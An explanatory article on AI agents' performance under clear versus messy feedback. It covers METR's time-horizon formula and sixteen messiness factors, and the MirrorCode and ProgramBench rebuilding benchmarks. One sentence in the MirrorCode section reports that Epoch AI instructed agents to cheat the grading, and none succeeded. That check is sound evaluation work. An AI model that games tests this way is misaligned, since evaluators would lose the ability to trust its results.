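# How AI agents perform on tasks with clear feedback and on tasks with messy or absent feedback

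## What feedback means for an AI agent, and how its performance is measured

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, taking actions, such as executing commands on a computer, and receiving the results. People use agents for programming, research and office work. Agents' success varies a good deal with the kind of work, even between tasks that would take a person equally long. One explanation is that agents tend to do better when they get clear feedback and can easily check their own work than when goals are vague, results come late or only a person can judge the outcome.

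Fixing a bug in a program that comes with a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and report any errors, is an easily checked task. An agent can change a line, run the tests, see which ones fail and try again as often as needed. An agent told to "make the quarterly report better" can also revise as often as it likes, but it gets no signal when the text improves. A reader has to judge whether each draft is better than the last, and may not do so for days.

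### The loop of acting and observing

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a simple version of the feedback loop. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools and manages its memory and instructions. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it and returns the output, including any error messages. The model sees this output before it writes the next command. The cycle ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit.

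OpenAI's o1 model ran in a more elaborate scaffold. The model drafted a plan, proposed three commands that followed the plan and three that ignored it, and rated all six on a scale from −2 to 2. The scaffold then ran the command with the highest average rating. Runtime feedback is information that reaches the agent during the work and bears on whether the work so far is right, such as a failing test or a measured running time. The ratings don't qualify, because they are the model's own guesses, made before any of the six commands has run. Much of what an agent observes during the work doesn't qualify either. For example, when an agent saves a new draft of a quarterly report, the computer confirms that the file exists, but this doesn't show whether the draft is good.

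Feedback also has to change what the agent does next. Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failed runs by cause and found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 had repeated the same failing action in 12 of 31 cases, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. In half of o1's failures, the agent gave up midway and submitted an answer that was nonsensical or that it had not checked. The two sets of failures are not strictly comparable, because o1 was failing at harder tasks. In a task built around an unfamiliar programming interface, agents typically guessed at the commands and opened the manual only after an error. A weak paragraph in a report triggers no error, so an agent that guessed while writing it could leave the guess uncorrected.

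Kwa and colleagues concluded from transcripts like these that all the models they tested often had difficulty telling whether their solutions were correct when they had neither clear feedback nor an easy way to check. This is an impression from reading runs by models from 2025 and earlier, and it does not quantify the effect.

### Feedback in training, at runtime and in grading

An AI agent can get feedback before it starts a job, while it works, or after it finishes. Feedback before the job comes through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempts that score well more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each attempt and rewards the correct ones.

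This method suits code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Thomas Kwa pointed out in a January 2026 post for METR that anything a program can grade can also serve as a training environment. A benchmark with automatic grading therefore tends to resemble what developers have trained their models on, and may overstate what those models can do.

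Grading happens after the agent finishes its work. An automatic grader is a program, often a test suite, that scores the result without human judgement. In holistic grading, a person judges whether the result is usable as a whole. Many benchmarks grade with held-out tests, which the agent never sees and so cannot use for guidance while it works.

For example, in one task from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems in METR's suite, the agent has to build a scaffold that makes an older model, GPT-3.5, good at programming-contest problems in Rust. The agent's score is the share of 175 held-out problems that GPT-3.5 then solves. A careful agent can create its own runtime feedback by collecting practice problems and measuring its progress on them. This takes some effort, and the feedback is useful only to the extent that the practice problems resemble the held-out ones.

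| Task | Could a program reward attempts in training? | Runtime feedback | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug, tests at hand | Yes | Strong: the agent runs the tests | Automatic |
| Fix a bug, tests held out | Yes | Only from checks the agent devises | Automatic |
| Guess a hidden function from costly probes | Yes | Weak | Automatic |
| Resolve an issue for a project's maintainers | Only if someone writes a check | Partial: the agent can run the code | Holistic |
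| Make the quarterly report better | Only with some substitute for the reader | None | Holistic |

The effects of different kinds of feedback are easy to confuse. Suppose researchers take finished code that passed its tests, show it to human reviewers, and find that the reviewers reject half of it. Both graders judged the same work, produced with the same runtime feedback, so the drop in score measures a difference between tests and reviewers. To measure the effect of runtime feedback, the researchers would have to take the tests away from the agent while it works and keep the grading the same.

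### Four properties that often get run together

Messiness refers to the ways real tasks are less tidy than benchmark tasks, and METR lists sixteen signs of it. Four broader properties are worth distinguishing, because a task can have any one of them without the others.

Vague instructions don't make clear what would count as success. A short instruction can still be clear. A request for the number of days in March 2022 has only one reading, even if it doesn't say how the answer will be scored. In one of METR's tasks, the agent had to find "the tallest building in the world in 1972". In one run, GPT-4o searched only among buildings completed that year, while o1-preview included older ones, as most people would. The question had a single answer that a program could grade instantly, so the problem was entirely in the wording.

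When runtime feedback is weak, an agent cannot tell how close it is to its goal, even if the goal is clear. In two of METR's tasks, the agent must work out a hidden function, with a penalty for each probe. The instructions are exact and the grading is automatic, yet Kwa and colleagues list both among the hardest tasks of their length for models.

Some results are hard for anyone to verify, even long after the agent has stopped. METR ran three models on a handful of real issues from one of its own software projects and had people score whether the solutions could be added to the project without changes. The project's maintainers needed about three and a half minutes per submission, and their scores correlated with one another at 88 to 91%. Outside contractors needed eight minutes, and their scores correlated at only 50 to 60%. A reliable verdict therefore requires someone who knows the project,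 and such people usually have little time to spare. The agents, however, could run the code and read error messages while they worked.

A task's environment may also change on its own or penalize mistakes. Chess has exact rules and an indisputable result, but a single blunder can still lose the game. These conditions limit the agent's ability to try again. An agent that can reset its workspace and retry can make a lot of progress with crude feedback, since learning only that an attempt was wrong is enough to rule it out. If the first mistake is permanent, the same feedback comes too late to help. Very few tasks in METR's original suite penalize single mistakes, and their environments rarely change unless the agent acts on them.

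These properties often occur together in ordinary work, so people treat them as one, but they need different remedies. For example, a clarifying question can clear up a vague instruction but won't restore a database that the agent has already deleted.

### The time horizon

To compare agents across such varied tasks, METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length, on this scale, at which the agent succeeds half the time, though researchers sometimes use another success rate, such as 80%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

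METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no such times, its researchers estimate. It then runs each agent several times on every task and fits this curve to the successes and failures:

p = sigmoid(β × log₂(h / t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's horizon and β is a slope that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm counts the doublings between the task and the horizon. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns the result into a probability. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a post from July 2025, puts the average β on METR's software and research tasks at roughly 0.6, which means that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. (METR (2026) writes the curve with natural logarithms,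 and on that scale the same slope comes out at about 0.87.)

If an agent has a two-hour horizon and a task takes a person 30 minutes, the ratio h / t is 4, or two doublings. The input to the sigmoid is then 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which gives a success probability of 0.77. For a two-hour task, the logarithm is zero and the probability is 0.50, so the agent's work on tasks of that length still needs checking. For an eight-hour task, the input is −1.2 and the probability falls to 0.23. An 80% chance of success requires an input of 1.39, which corresponds to a task 2.3 doublings below the horizon, or about 24 minutes long. This is consistent with the data of Kwa and colleagues, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

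The formula's prediction depends on whose completion time is used for t. On METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One issue, which asked for simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93. With o1's horizon of about 39 minutes and the average slope, the formula predicts 86% success using the maintainer's time and 32% using the contractor's. o1 scored zero in all eight attempts. That result is far less surprising using the contractor's time, and METR generally advises treating its task lengths as the time a newcomer with little background would need. But the maintainers graded these attempts by hand, and stricter grading may explain part of the shortfall.

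An agent's time horizon also depends on the type of task. In a July 2025 post, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software and reasoning. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) cited an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's suite, and judged that agents already seemed to pass 100 hours on extremely well-specified software jobs such as writing a C compiler. The contrast is consistent with the idea that precise goals help, but the 100-hour figure is an informed impression from a few showcase projects, not an estimate from a fitted curve. METR's original suite could not settle the question either, because every task in it was graded automatically. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and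 more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reported.

### Why task length has to be held fixed

Messy tasks tend to be long. In Kwa and colleagues' suite, for example, very few short tasks had a high messiness score. A raw comparison of tidy and messy tasks therefore mixes the effect of messiness with the effect of length, and the formula can help separate them.

If the agent with the two-hour horizon succeeded at 77% of tidy half-hour tasks and 20% of messy four-hour tasks, the gap would be 57 points. Length would account for 42 of those points, because the curve predicts only 35% success on ordinary four-hour tasks. Messiness might explain the remaining 15. Researchers call the observed success rate minus the rate predicted from length the excess success rate, which here would be −15 points.

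The correction is only as accurate as the human times and the curve behind it. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. If the recorded time for a two-hour task is three times too short, the formula predicts 72% success for an agent that actually succeeds 50% of the time, so a perfectly tidy task shows an excess of −22 points. Random errors of this sort average out over many tasks, but systematic ones do not, and the longest tasks, where messiness is most common, more often have estimated times than measured ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the rate at which horizons double would barely change.

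The assumed relationship between human time and difficulty is also open to doubt. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose steadily elsewhere. A standard correction for human time assumes that success drops across that range too, so someone using it could mistake the absence of a drop for an effect of some other property of the tasks.

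Even a perfect correction would leave much of the variation in performance unexplained. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. If only length mattered, it would have had a roughly even chance on each.

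## METR's sixteen signs of a messy task

METR's researchers had the impression that agents did worse on messy tasks, and in early 2025 they tried to measure by how much. Kwa and colleagues gave each task a messiness score, which is the number of the sixteen signs of messiness it had, and compared the scores with the agents' success rates. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o3, with a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Later agents have far surpassed those in the study.

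### Where the list came from

The impression came from reading transcripts. METR chose types of task on which newer models clearly beat older ones, such as training machine-learning models, reverse engineering and security puzzles. Contractors then read all the models' runs on those tasks and noted what had and had not improved.

Newer models were much better at recovering from errors that the computer reported. In one debugging task, GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash, tried many times to fix the resulting syntax error and gave up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newer model, damaged a file in the same task, leaving duplicated functions and bad indentation. It also received error messages, and after several failed patches it recovered by rewriting the whole file.

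Every model still had trouble judging a solution it couldn't easily check, and still tended to guess first and look things up only after an error. In one security puzzle, agents had to open a file in an unknown text encoding. They guessed an encoding, got an error and tried others one by one. A standard command would have identified the encoding at once, but Kwa and colleagues never saw an agent run it. Guessing wasted steps and worked only because each wrong guess produced an error.

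METR had selected these tasks because models had improved on them, so the transcripts are not a fair sample of agents' failures. For the list, the researchers looked for features that might make real work systematically harder than METR's tasks and that seemed likely to affect how well agents do.

### The sixteen factors

Each factor is a yes-or-no question, and each yes adds one point. Kwa and colleagues give a single list, but the factors fall into four rough groups.

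| Group | Factor | A task gets the point if ... |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback and scoring | No verification provided | the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer or score during the work, and checking takes real effort |
| | Scoring not purely automatic | a program alone cannot settle the score |
| | Scoring not fully explained | the instructions leave out part of how scoring works, and this makes the best course of action uncertain |
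| | Implicit requirements | a result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless for its evident purpose, and the grading checks for this |
| | Effects hard to trace | the agent has trouble telling whether it caused a change or something else did |
| Limited or irreversible moves | Limited resource | success depends on careful use of something that runs out, such as a fixed number of queries |
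| | Hard to reset | the agent cannot easily return to the starting state |
| | Irreversible mistakes | a fairly weak practitioner might well make an early mistake that permanently lowers the best possible score |
| Changing or adversarial surroundings | Changing environment | things that matter to success change even if the agent does nothing |
| | Exploited weaknesses | an opponent or hostile program takes advantage of poor choices |
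| | Real-time coordination | the agent has to coordinate with others as events unfold, or manage several live processes at once |
| Novelty and information seeking | Information seeking | the agent has to find out things that nobody would expect it to know beforehand |
| | Novel situation | an unusual constraint or property accounts for much of the difficulty |
| | Real-life source | the task represents a complete real job or comes from a real problem, and nobody has deliberately simplified it |
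| | Self-modification | the agent has to change part of itself or build itself a new tool |
| | Self-improvement | the agent has to make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |

The feedback group mixes factors about the feedback an agent gets while working, such as a provided way to check answers, with factors about grading, such as whether a program alone can score the task. None of the sixteen factors concerns training, so a type of task that developers have trained their models on can get the same messiness score as one that is new to the models.

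Whether a task gets the point for implicit requirements depends partly on how it is graded. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to train a good small language model. A model that meets the stated accuracy target but takes a minute to produce each word fragment is not much use. The task gets the point only if the grading would catch this. Otherwise, the same instructions get a lower messiness score, even though the slow model is no more useful.

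Effects can be hard to trace even when feedback is plentiful. Suppose an agent is trying to speed up a network of computers that occasionally slows down by itself. The agent can measure the speed after each change, but a slow result might be due to the change, a busy hour or chance. Adding code to record what happens can also alter the system's behaviour, making the cause even harder to find.

Several definitions exclude ordinary difficulties. Limits on time or computing budget don't make a task resource-limited, because almost every task has them. An environment can still count as easy to reset even if an agent could wreck it by deleting everything in it, because that mistake is too obvious to count. Managing several training runs at once is real-time coordination, but watching one is not. Data that improves the agent at one narrow job counts as self-modification but not as self-improvement.

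Other definitions require a difficult guess, and two careful labellers could easily disagree about the answer. For irreversible mistakes, the labeller has to picture someone at the 20th percentile of people with a background in the field. The task gets the point if this person would have more than a 20% chance, in the first half of their working time, of making a mistake that does permanent damage.

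Two METR contractors and one researcher labelled the tasks in RE-Bench and HCAST. HCAST is a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and Kwa and colleagues used 97 of them. The labellers skipped the 66 shortest tasks in the suite, which are single steps that take seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password.

### Scoring one task

Agents did badly at guessing a hidden function even though it is a tidy puzzle, which makes it a useful test of the list. Kwa and colleagues do not give the labels for individual tasks, so this example applies their definitions to an invented version. An agent can send a number to a hidden function and see what comes back, but it loses a point for each query. At the end it submits a formula, which a program compares with the true function. The instructions explain the scoring in full.

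This task scores 6. It gets one point for information seeking, because probing an unfamiliar system is the example in the definition. It gets another because it provides no way to verify an answer, so the agent has to use queries to test its formula. It gets two more because queries are a limited resource and the agent cannot reset the task to get them back. The fifth point is for the possibility of irreversible mistakes, since a weak programmer would quite likely waste some queries early on. The sixth is for novelty, because the charge for queries is an unusual constraint that makes the puzzle much harder.

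The other ten factors are absent. For example, a program does all the scoring, the function does not change, and there is no opponent. The puzzle also has no practical purpose that a technically correct answer could fail to serve.

If queries were free, the agent could not run out of them or waste them, and the task would lose its unusual constraint. The points for information seeking and perhaps for the lack of a provided check would remain. The score would still fall by four or five points, because several factors describe consequences of the same design choice, the limit on queries.

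Adding the factors with equal weights therefore counts some features of a task several times. It also gives the same score to tasks with little in common. A task might score 4 because the agent cannot check its work and has to guess what the grader wants, or because the task involves an opponent, a changing environment, live coordination and a real-life source. If agents did badly on both kinds of task, a reader could not tell from the total whether feedback had anything to do with it. A 2026 study tested about 25 task properties one at a time and found little pattern.

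### Messier tasks had lower success rates

The average task in HCAST and RE-Bench scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

The researchers used the excess success rate to separate the effect of messiness from that of task length. In one place they define it as the observed success rate minus the rate predicted from length, and in another as that difference divided by the predicted rate. If length predicts 40% success and the agent achieves 30%, the first definition gives −10 percentage points and the second gives −25%. If length predicts 10% and the agent achieves 5%, the first gives a smaller gap of −5 points, but the second gives a larger one of −50%.

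METR plotted this difference, the excess success, against messiness and fitted a line to the HCAST tasks. The line's slope is −0.081, so each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower than length alone would predict.

If two tasks are the same length but one has a messiness score of 2 and the other a score of 6, the line predicts a gap in success rates of 4 × 8.1, or about 32 percentage points. If length alone predicts 50% success for both, and agents succeed on tasks of average messiness about as often as length predicts, the success rate would be about 60% on the tidier task and 27% on the messier one. For a single agent with the average slope in METR's time-horizon formula, making a task nearly five times as long should cause a drop of about the same size.

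A straight line can't describe the effect for every task. If length predicts only 15% success, the same calculation gives the messier task a success rate of −8%. Kwa and colleagues meant the line to give only a rough idea of the size of the effect. It is even less reliable for writing a research paper, because they had no task with a messiness score in that range.

The messiness score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in excess success between tasks (R² = 0.251). The rest comes from other properties of the tasks, errors in the human times and chance. Some of these properties probably affect many models, because when one model did worse on a task than the task's length predicted, others tended to as well (the average correlation between models was about 0.38).

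Some of the sixteen factors could hardly have contributed to the slope. A program scored every task in the suite, no task involved dealing with other autonomous agents, and few required careful use of a limited resource. One factor covers work that a person has to judge, but the result therefore offers almost no evidence about such work.

### Other explanations for the slope

Kwa and colleagues say they chose the factors partly because they expected models of the time to struggle with them. All of the factors also tend to make tasks harder. A list chosen this way is likely to correlate more strongly with failure than a neutral list of task properties would. The researchers expected the score to work less well for models released long before or after the study, because those models might have different weaknesses.

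Errors in the human times could also produce part of the slope. METR counts only successful attempts, and on long tasks more than half of attempts often failed. The recorded times for those tasks therefore probably come from the quicker people and are too short, so agents would do worse than the times predict. Since messy tasks tend to be long, this could look like an effect of messiness.

Some errors run in the opposite direction. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that no paid tester completed successfully. METR's data listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. METR based the estimate mainly on hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both of them earned more if the number was higher. An inflated time lowers the predicted success rate, so agents seem to do better than expected and any effect of messiness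 is harder to see. The contributor found that leaving out all the estimated times barely changed the trend in time horizons, which is reassuring about the trend but doesn't test the messiness slope.

Holding length fixed has a different drawback, because messiness can itself make a task longer. If poor documentation doubles the time a person needs, the longer time already lowers the predicted success rate. The excess success rate then reflects only the harm beyond what the extra length predicts, and the slope of 8.1 points estimates only that additional harm. Making a particular job messier could lower an agent's success rate by more.

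### Progress on tidy and messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues also asked whether agents were improving more slowly on messy tasks. They divided the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks into those shorter and longer than an hour, then divided each group into tidier and messier tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both tidier and messier tasks. Success rates were still lower on messy tasks, but they found no sign that progress on these had plateaued or was much slower.

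Performance on messy tasks could be catching up by other measures even if the gap in success rates stays the same. Suppose success rose from 30% to 70% on tidy tasks and from 10% to 50% on messy ones. The odds of success would have grown about fivefold on the tidy tasks and ninefold on the messy ones. With the average slope in METR's formula, these gains would correspond to a time horizon about 7 times as long for tidy tasks and 13 times as long for messy ones.

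The groups were also small. HCAST and RE-Bench together supplied about a hundred tasks, an average of about 26 for each of the four groups, and few short tasks were messy. Thomas Kwa acknowledged in a January 2026 METR post that the data were insufficient for some analyses of subsets. The split is stronger evidence against a complete standstill on messy tasks than against moderately slower progress.

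In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin draws a more critical conclusion from the same comparison. No model in the chart he examined succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He regards that half as more realistic and thinks METR should have made this its main result. Readers who want to know how often agents of that period could finish such tasks do need the success rate as well as its growth.

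The messier half also contains more of the long tasks, so the 30% figure does not isolate the effect of messiness. Messiness also differs from realism, since only one of the sixteen factors is whether a task comes from real life. The hidden-function puzzle scores 6 even though it doesn't resemble most people's jobs, while an ordinary repair to a real program could score much lower.

### Scrambling the file names

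METR also tried making a task messier on purpose. In the original version, an agent searched nested folders for the answer to a question about one document: "According to the AR report, how many tasks did the best-performing agent complete?" For the messier version, the researchers replaced the folder names with random numbers and gave the files uninformative names such as "final". They also removed the mention of the AR report and told the agent to look for the answer somewhere in the folders.

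People took much longer on the scrambled version, 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of the agent, running o1, rose from 34% to 50%. Given o1's horizon of 39 minutes, the time-horizon formula predicts that the longer human time would lower the success rate from 60% to 43%. The agent was therefore 26 points below the prediction on the original version and about 7 points above it on the scrambled one.

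The transcripts suggest that o1 found the document less often in the original version because it often searched the files for the exact words "AR report". The document was called the "ARA report", so the search found nothing and o1 guessed. Without the misleading name, o1 searched more broadly. An empty search result gave o1 some runtime feedback that the search term might be wrong, but o1 often failed to act on it.

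The experiment changed the instructions as well as the files, and the transcripts suggest that o1 improved because of the instructions. The result therefore does not show that scrambled names help agents. To isolate the effect of the names, METR would have needed a version with scrambled files and the original question. The sample was also modest, at about a hundred runs across the two versions. If METR split them equally, the 16-point difference is about 1.6 standard errors, which could be chance.

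Kwa and colleagues take the result as a warning that it is hard to predict how a given kind of mess will affect an agent. The change more than doubled the time people needed, but it does not clearly match any of the sixteen factors. Both versions required the agent to seek information, and the odd file names might at most have made the situation novel. The list is meant to predict what makes tasks hard for agents, and here even the direction of the effect would have been hard to predict.

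### Issues from METR's own software

METR's trial on five of its own software issues tests the effect of messiness under more natural conditions. The staff needed this work done, and the researchers did not restrict the sample to issues that a program could grade. They split one issue in two because it described separate pieces of work. Maintainers scored a solution 1 if they could add it to the project as it stood, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed small but necessary changes, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

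The table covers the issues that both maintainers and outside contractors attempted. It compares o1's average scores with the success rates the time-horizon formula predicts from each group's times.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Predicted from maintainer's time | Predicted from contractor's time | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that fails on a missing file path | 5 min | 81 min | 86% | 35% | 0.875 |
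| Reweight runs in a statistical resampling procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 64% | 28% | 0 |
| Second part of the divided issue | 5 min | 69 min | 86% | 38% | 0.85 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 86% | 32% | 0 |

o1's scores average 0.43, which is below the 80% average predicted from the maintainers' times but above the 33% predicted from the contractors' times. The comparison is rough because the scores include partial credit and there are only four issues. Also, the contractor on the resampling issue scored only 0.25, so the 113 minutes did not produce an acceptable solution. o1 scored zero on the two remaining tasks, for which METR had no contractor times.

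The contractors often had trouble because they did not know the project's tools and had to ask what they were. The models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the code, meaning what experienced staff know and the instructions leave out, such as where similar bugs have appeared before or whether the organization prefers a quick patch to a thorough repair. None of the sixteen factors specifically covers this context. In his January 2026 post, Kwa listed lack of context, poor definition and messiness as separate ways METR's benchmarks differ from real work.

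Witkin argues that the maintainers are the better standard, because employers usually give work to people who know how to do it. On this view, the contractors' slow times make METR's agents look more capable than they are. The right standard depends on whom an agent would replace, which would be a contractor for a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer for a one-off repair, but a maintainer for a team deciding whether to give its own maintainer's work to an agent.

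### Results from later models

Agents have improved greatly since METR fitted the slope. Kwa's post put the growth in time horizons at about sixfold in nine months, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Tasks that agents now complete almost every time leave no room for a difference of 8 points per messiness factor.

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritize. Those choices resemble the difficulties behind two of the sixteen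 factors: implicit requirements and scoring that the instructions do not fully explain. METR's summary does not give the frequency of these mistakes, so they cannot be used to re-estimate the slope.

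## Rebuilding whole programs against a precise specification

Most tasks in METR's original suite take a person less than a day, which is too short to show how far an agent can get when its feedback is nearly perfect. In 2026 METR and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released a benchmark called MirrorCode. Its goals are exact and agents can easily check their work, but the largest tasks might take an engineer months.

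### How MirrorCode works

In each task of Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, programming language interpreters, and cryptography and compression software. The agent can run the original program on any input and see the output. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, but has no internet access, so it can't look up the source code.

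For example, an agent rebuilding a tool that reorders the columns of a table could run the original on a small table, write its own version, run that on the same table and compare the results. It could then try an empty table or a column that doesn't exist. The new program has to match the original exactly, including its error messages, so even a missing space counts as a mistake.

The agent can also run its code against the visible tests at any time. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and Epoch AI holds out 34% of them on average, so an agent that only stored the expected outputs of the visible tests would fail the held-out ones. Scoring happens in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so the agent can't submit code that just calls it. Epoch AI instructed agents to cheat, and none succeeded against the current version.

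A MirrorCode task would probably get only one or two points on METR's list of messiness factors, mainly for information seeking. It resembles METR's hidden-function puzzles, which agents found unusually hard for their length, but it is far larger and does not penalize the agent for each query.

An agent with good feedback still needs enough computing budget to use it. Many coding benchmarks allow $1 to $10 per task, but a single run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days, with no human involvement, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In the preliminary results from April, Claude Opus 4.6 was still making progress on Pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple, when it reached its usage limit, according to Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026). A smaller budget would have made the agent look less capable than it was.

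### What agents have rebuilt

The best-known result is for gotree, a program for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR estimate that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The range is wide because human times for projects of this size are uncertain.

The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on a rare case in a little-used command for editing dates. Epoch AI treats this as a near-perfect rebuild, but a program counts as solved only if it passes every test. This rule is strict for large programs. An agent with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each of 2,001 tests would pass them all only about 14% of the time.

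In the results published in June 2026, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Even on tasks they failed, models typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30% of tasks, all of them simpler programs such as a calendar utility.

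Across all models and runs, agents perfectly rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs at least once, according to the MirrorCode paper as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*. Four more programs had a run that passed over 99% of tests, and the remaining four never did. Agents struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code, and also had particular trouble with a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email. These tasks offer the same kind of feedback as the others, so exact feedback was not enough for agents to complete every program.

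The Decoder reported that no model solved any of the largest programs, but the paper lists Pkl, which has 61,000 lines of code, among the programs that Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt. Both could be right if the paper counts near-perfect rebuilds as successes here, as Epoch AI does for gotree.

Epoch AI now regularly updates a leaderboard and still describes MirrorCode as not fully solved. The leaderboard uses a different setup from the June results, so its scores are not comparable to the 56%.

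| | June 2026 results | Current leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | The 15 medium and large ones |
| Languages for the new program | Six for small and medium programs | Two, usually Go and the less common Ada |
| Budget per attempt | 1 billion tokens, except for large programs | 10 billion tokens |
| Time limit | None | 7 days |

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Leaving out the small programs, which all the tested models rebuilt reliably, makes the leaderboard harder. The larger budget for medium programs makes it easier, and the time limit would have cut off the 19-day run.

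### Whether agents remember the original code

The target programs are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training. An agent that remembered that code would need less feedback, and its success would be weaker evidence that testing and repairing works.

Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorized them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorization was neither necessary nor sufficient for success, though Epoch AI says it may have contributed. The screen could also miss cases where a model remembers how programs of a certain type are usually organized but can't reproduce any particular one.

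*ProgramBench Vetted*, from the evaluation company Vetto, argues that a model that has seen a program's code may still be unable to reconstruct it from the program's behaviour. It compares this to a known weakness of language models, which may learn a fact in one direction but fail to recall it in the other. This argument makes memorization a less likely explanation for the MirrorCode results, but it rests on an analogy.

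### A similar benchmark without ready-made tests

ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, also asks agents to rebuild programs that they can run but not read. Its 200 tasks range from small utilities to large programs such as the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. The agent gets the documentation but no tests, so it has to create its own checks by running the original. According to Vetto, four leading agents spent 23 to 34% of their actions doing this.

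None of the nine models in Meta's original ProgramBench evaluation fully rebuilt a single program. The missing tests may not be the only reason for the contrast with MirrorCode, because ProgramBench includes much larger programs and limits agents to six hours and a thousand steps. Its documentation also covers only part of the behaviour that the hidden tests check.

### Why testing and repairing works

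In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, set out an explanation for agents' success on such projects in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. (SWE stands for software engineering.)

The agent starts with tests that it was given or wrote itself, and keeps fixing whatever fails until its budget runs out. If it misunderstands a requirement or makes a poor decision, a later test is likely to expose the problem while it can still be fixed, so a single mistake rarely ruins the project.

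Suppose a program has 200 separate parts, and an agent gets each part right 90% of the time.

- If the agent can't check its work, the chance that all 200 parts are right is 0.9^200, which is less than one in a billion.
- If tests catch every mistake and the agent redoes each part until it passes, it ends up with a correct program after about 222 attempts on average.
- If the tests miss one mistake in 20, the finished program will contain about one mistake on average, and the chance that it has none is about a third.

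The agent is equally skilled in all three cases. Real software is harder to get right than this, because its parts depend on one another and fixing one can break another.

Greenblatt says the method works best when the agent can improve the program bit by bit and see from the results what needs fixing, when a good set of tests is fairly easy to create, and when running the tests is not too hard. Many programs that take text commands and produce text output meet all three conditions. An agent's tests can contain its own misunderstandings, so Greenblatt suggests having several agents write the tests or improving them as the work goes on.

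An agent that always noticed and fixed its mistakes could finish a project of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Greenblatt infers that as agents approach this point, each doubling of their horizon should be easier than the last. He thinks this has already begun for large, easily checked software projects.

### Tasks that need new ideas

Greenblatt limits his strongest claims to tasks that require little ideation, meaning coming up with ideas that aren't already on the internet. An agent can learn from a failed test that its sorting routine is wrong, but the test won't give it a faster algorithm that nobody has published. He also expects step-by-step repair to work less well for software that relies heavily on algorithms or runs on many machines at once, because the overall design matters more.

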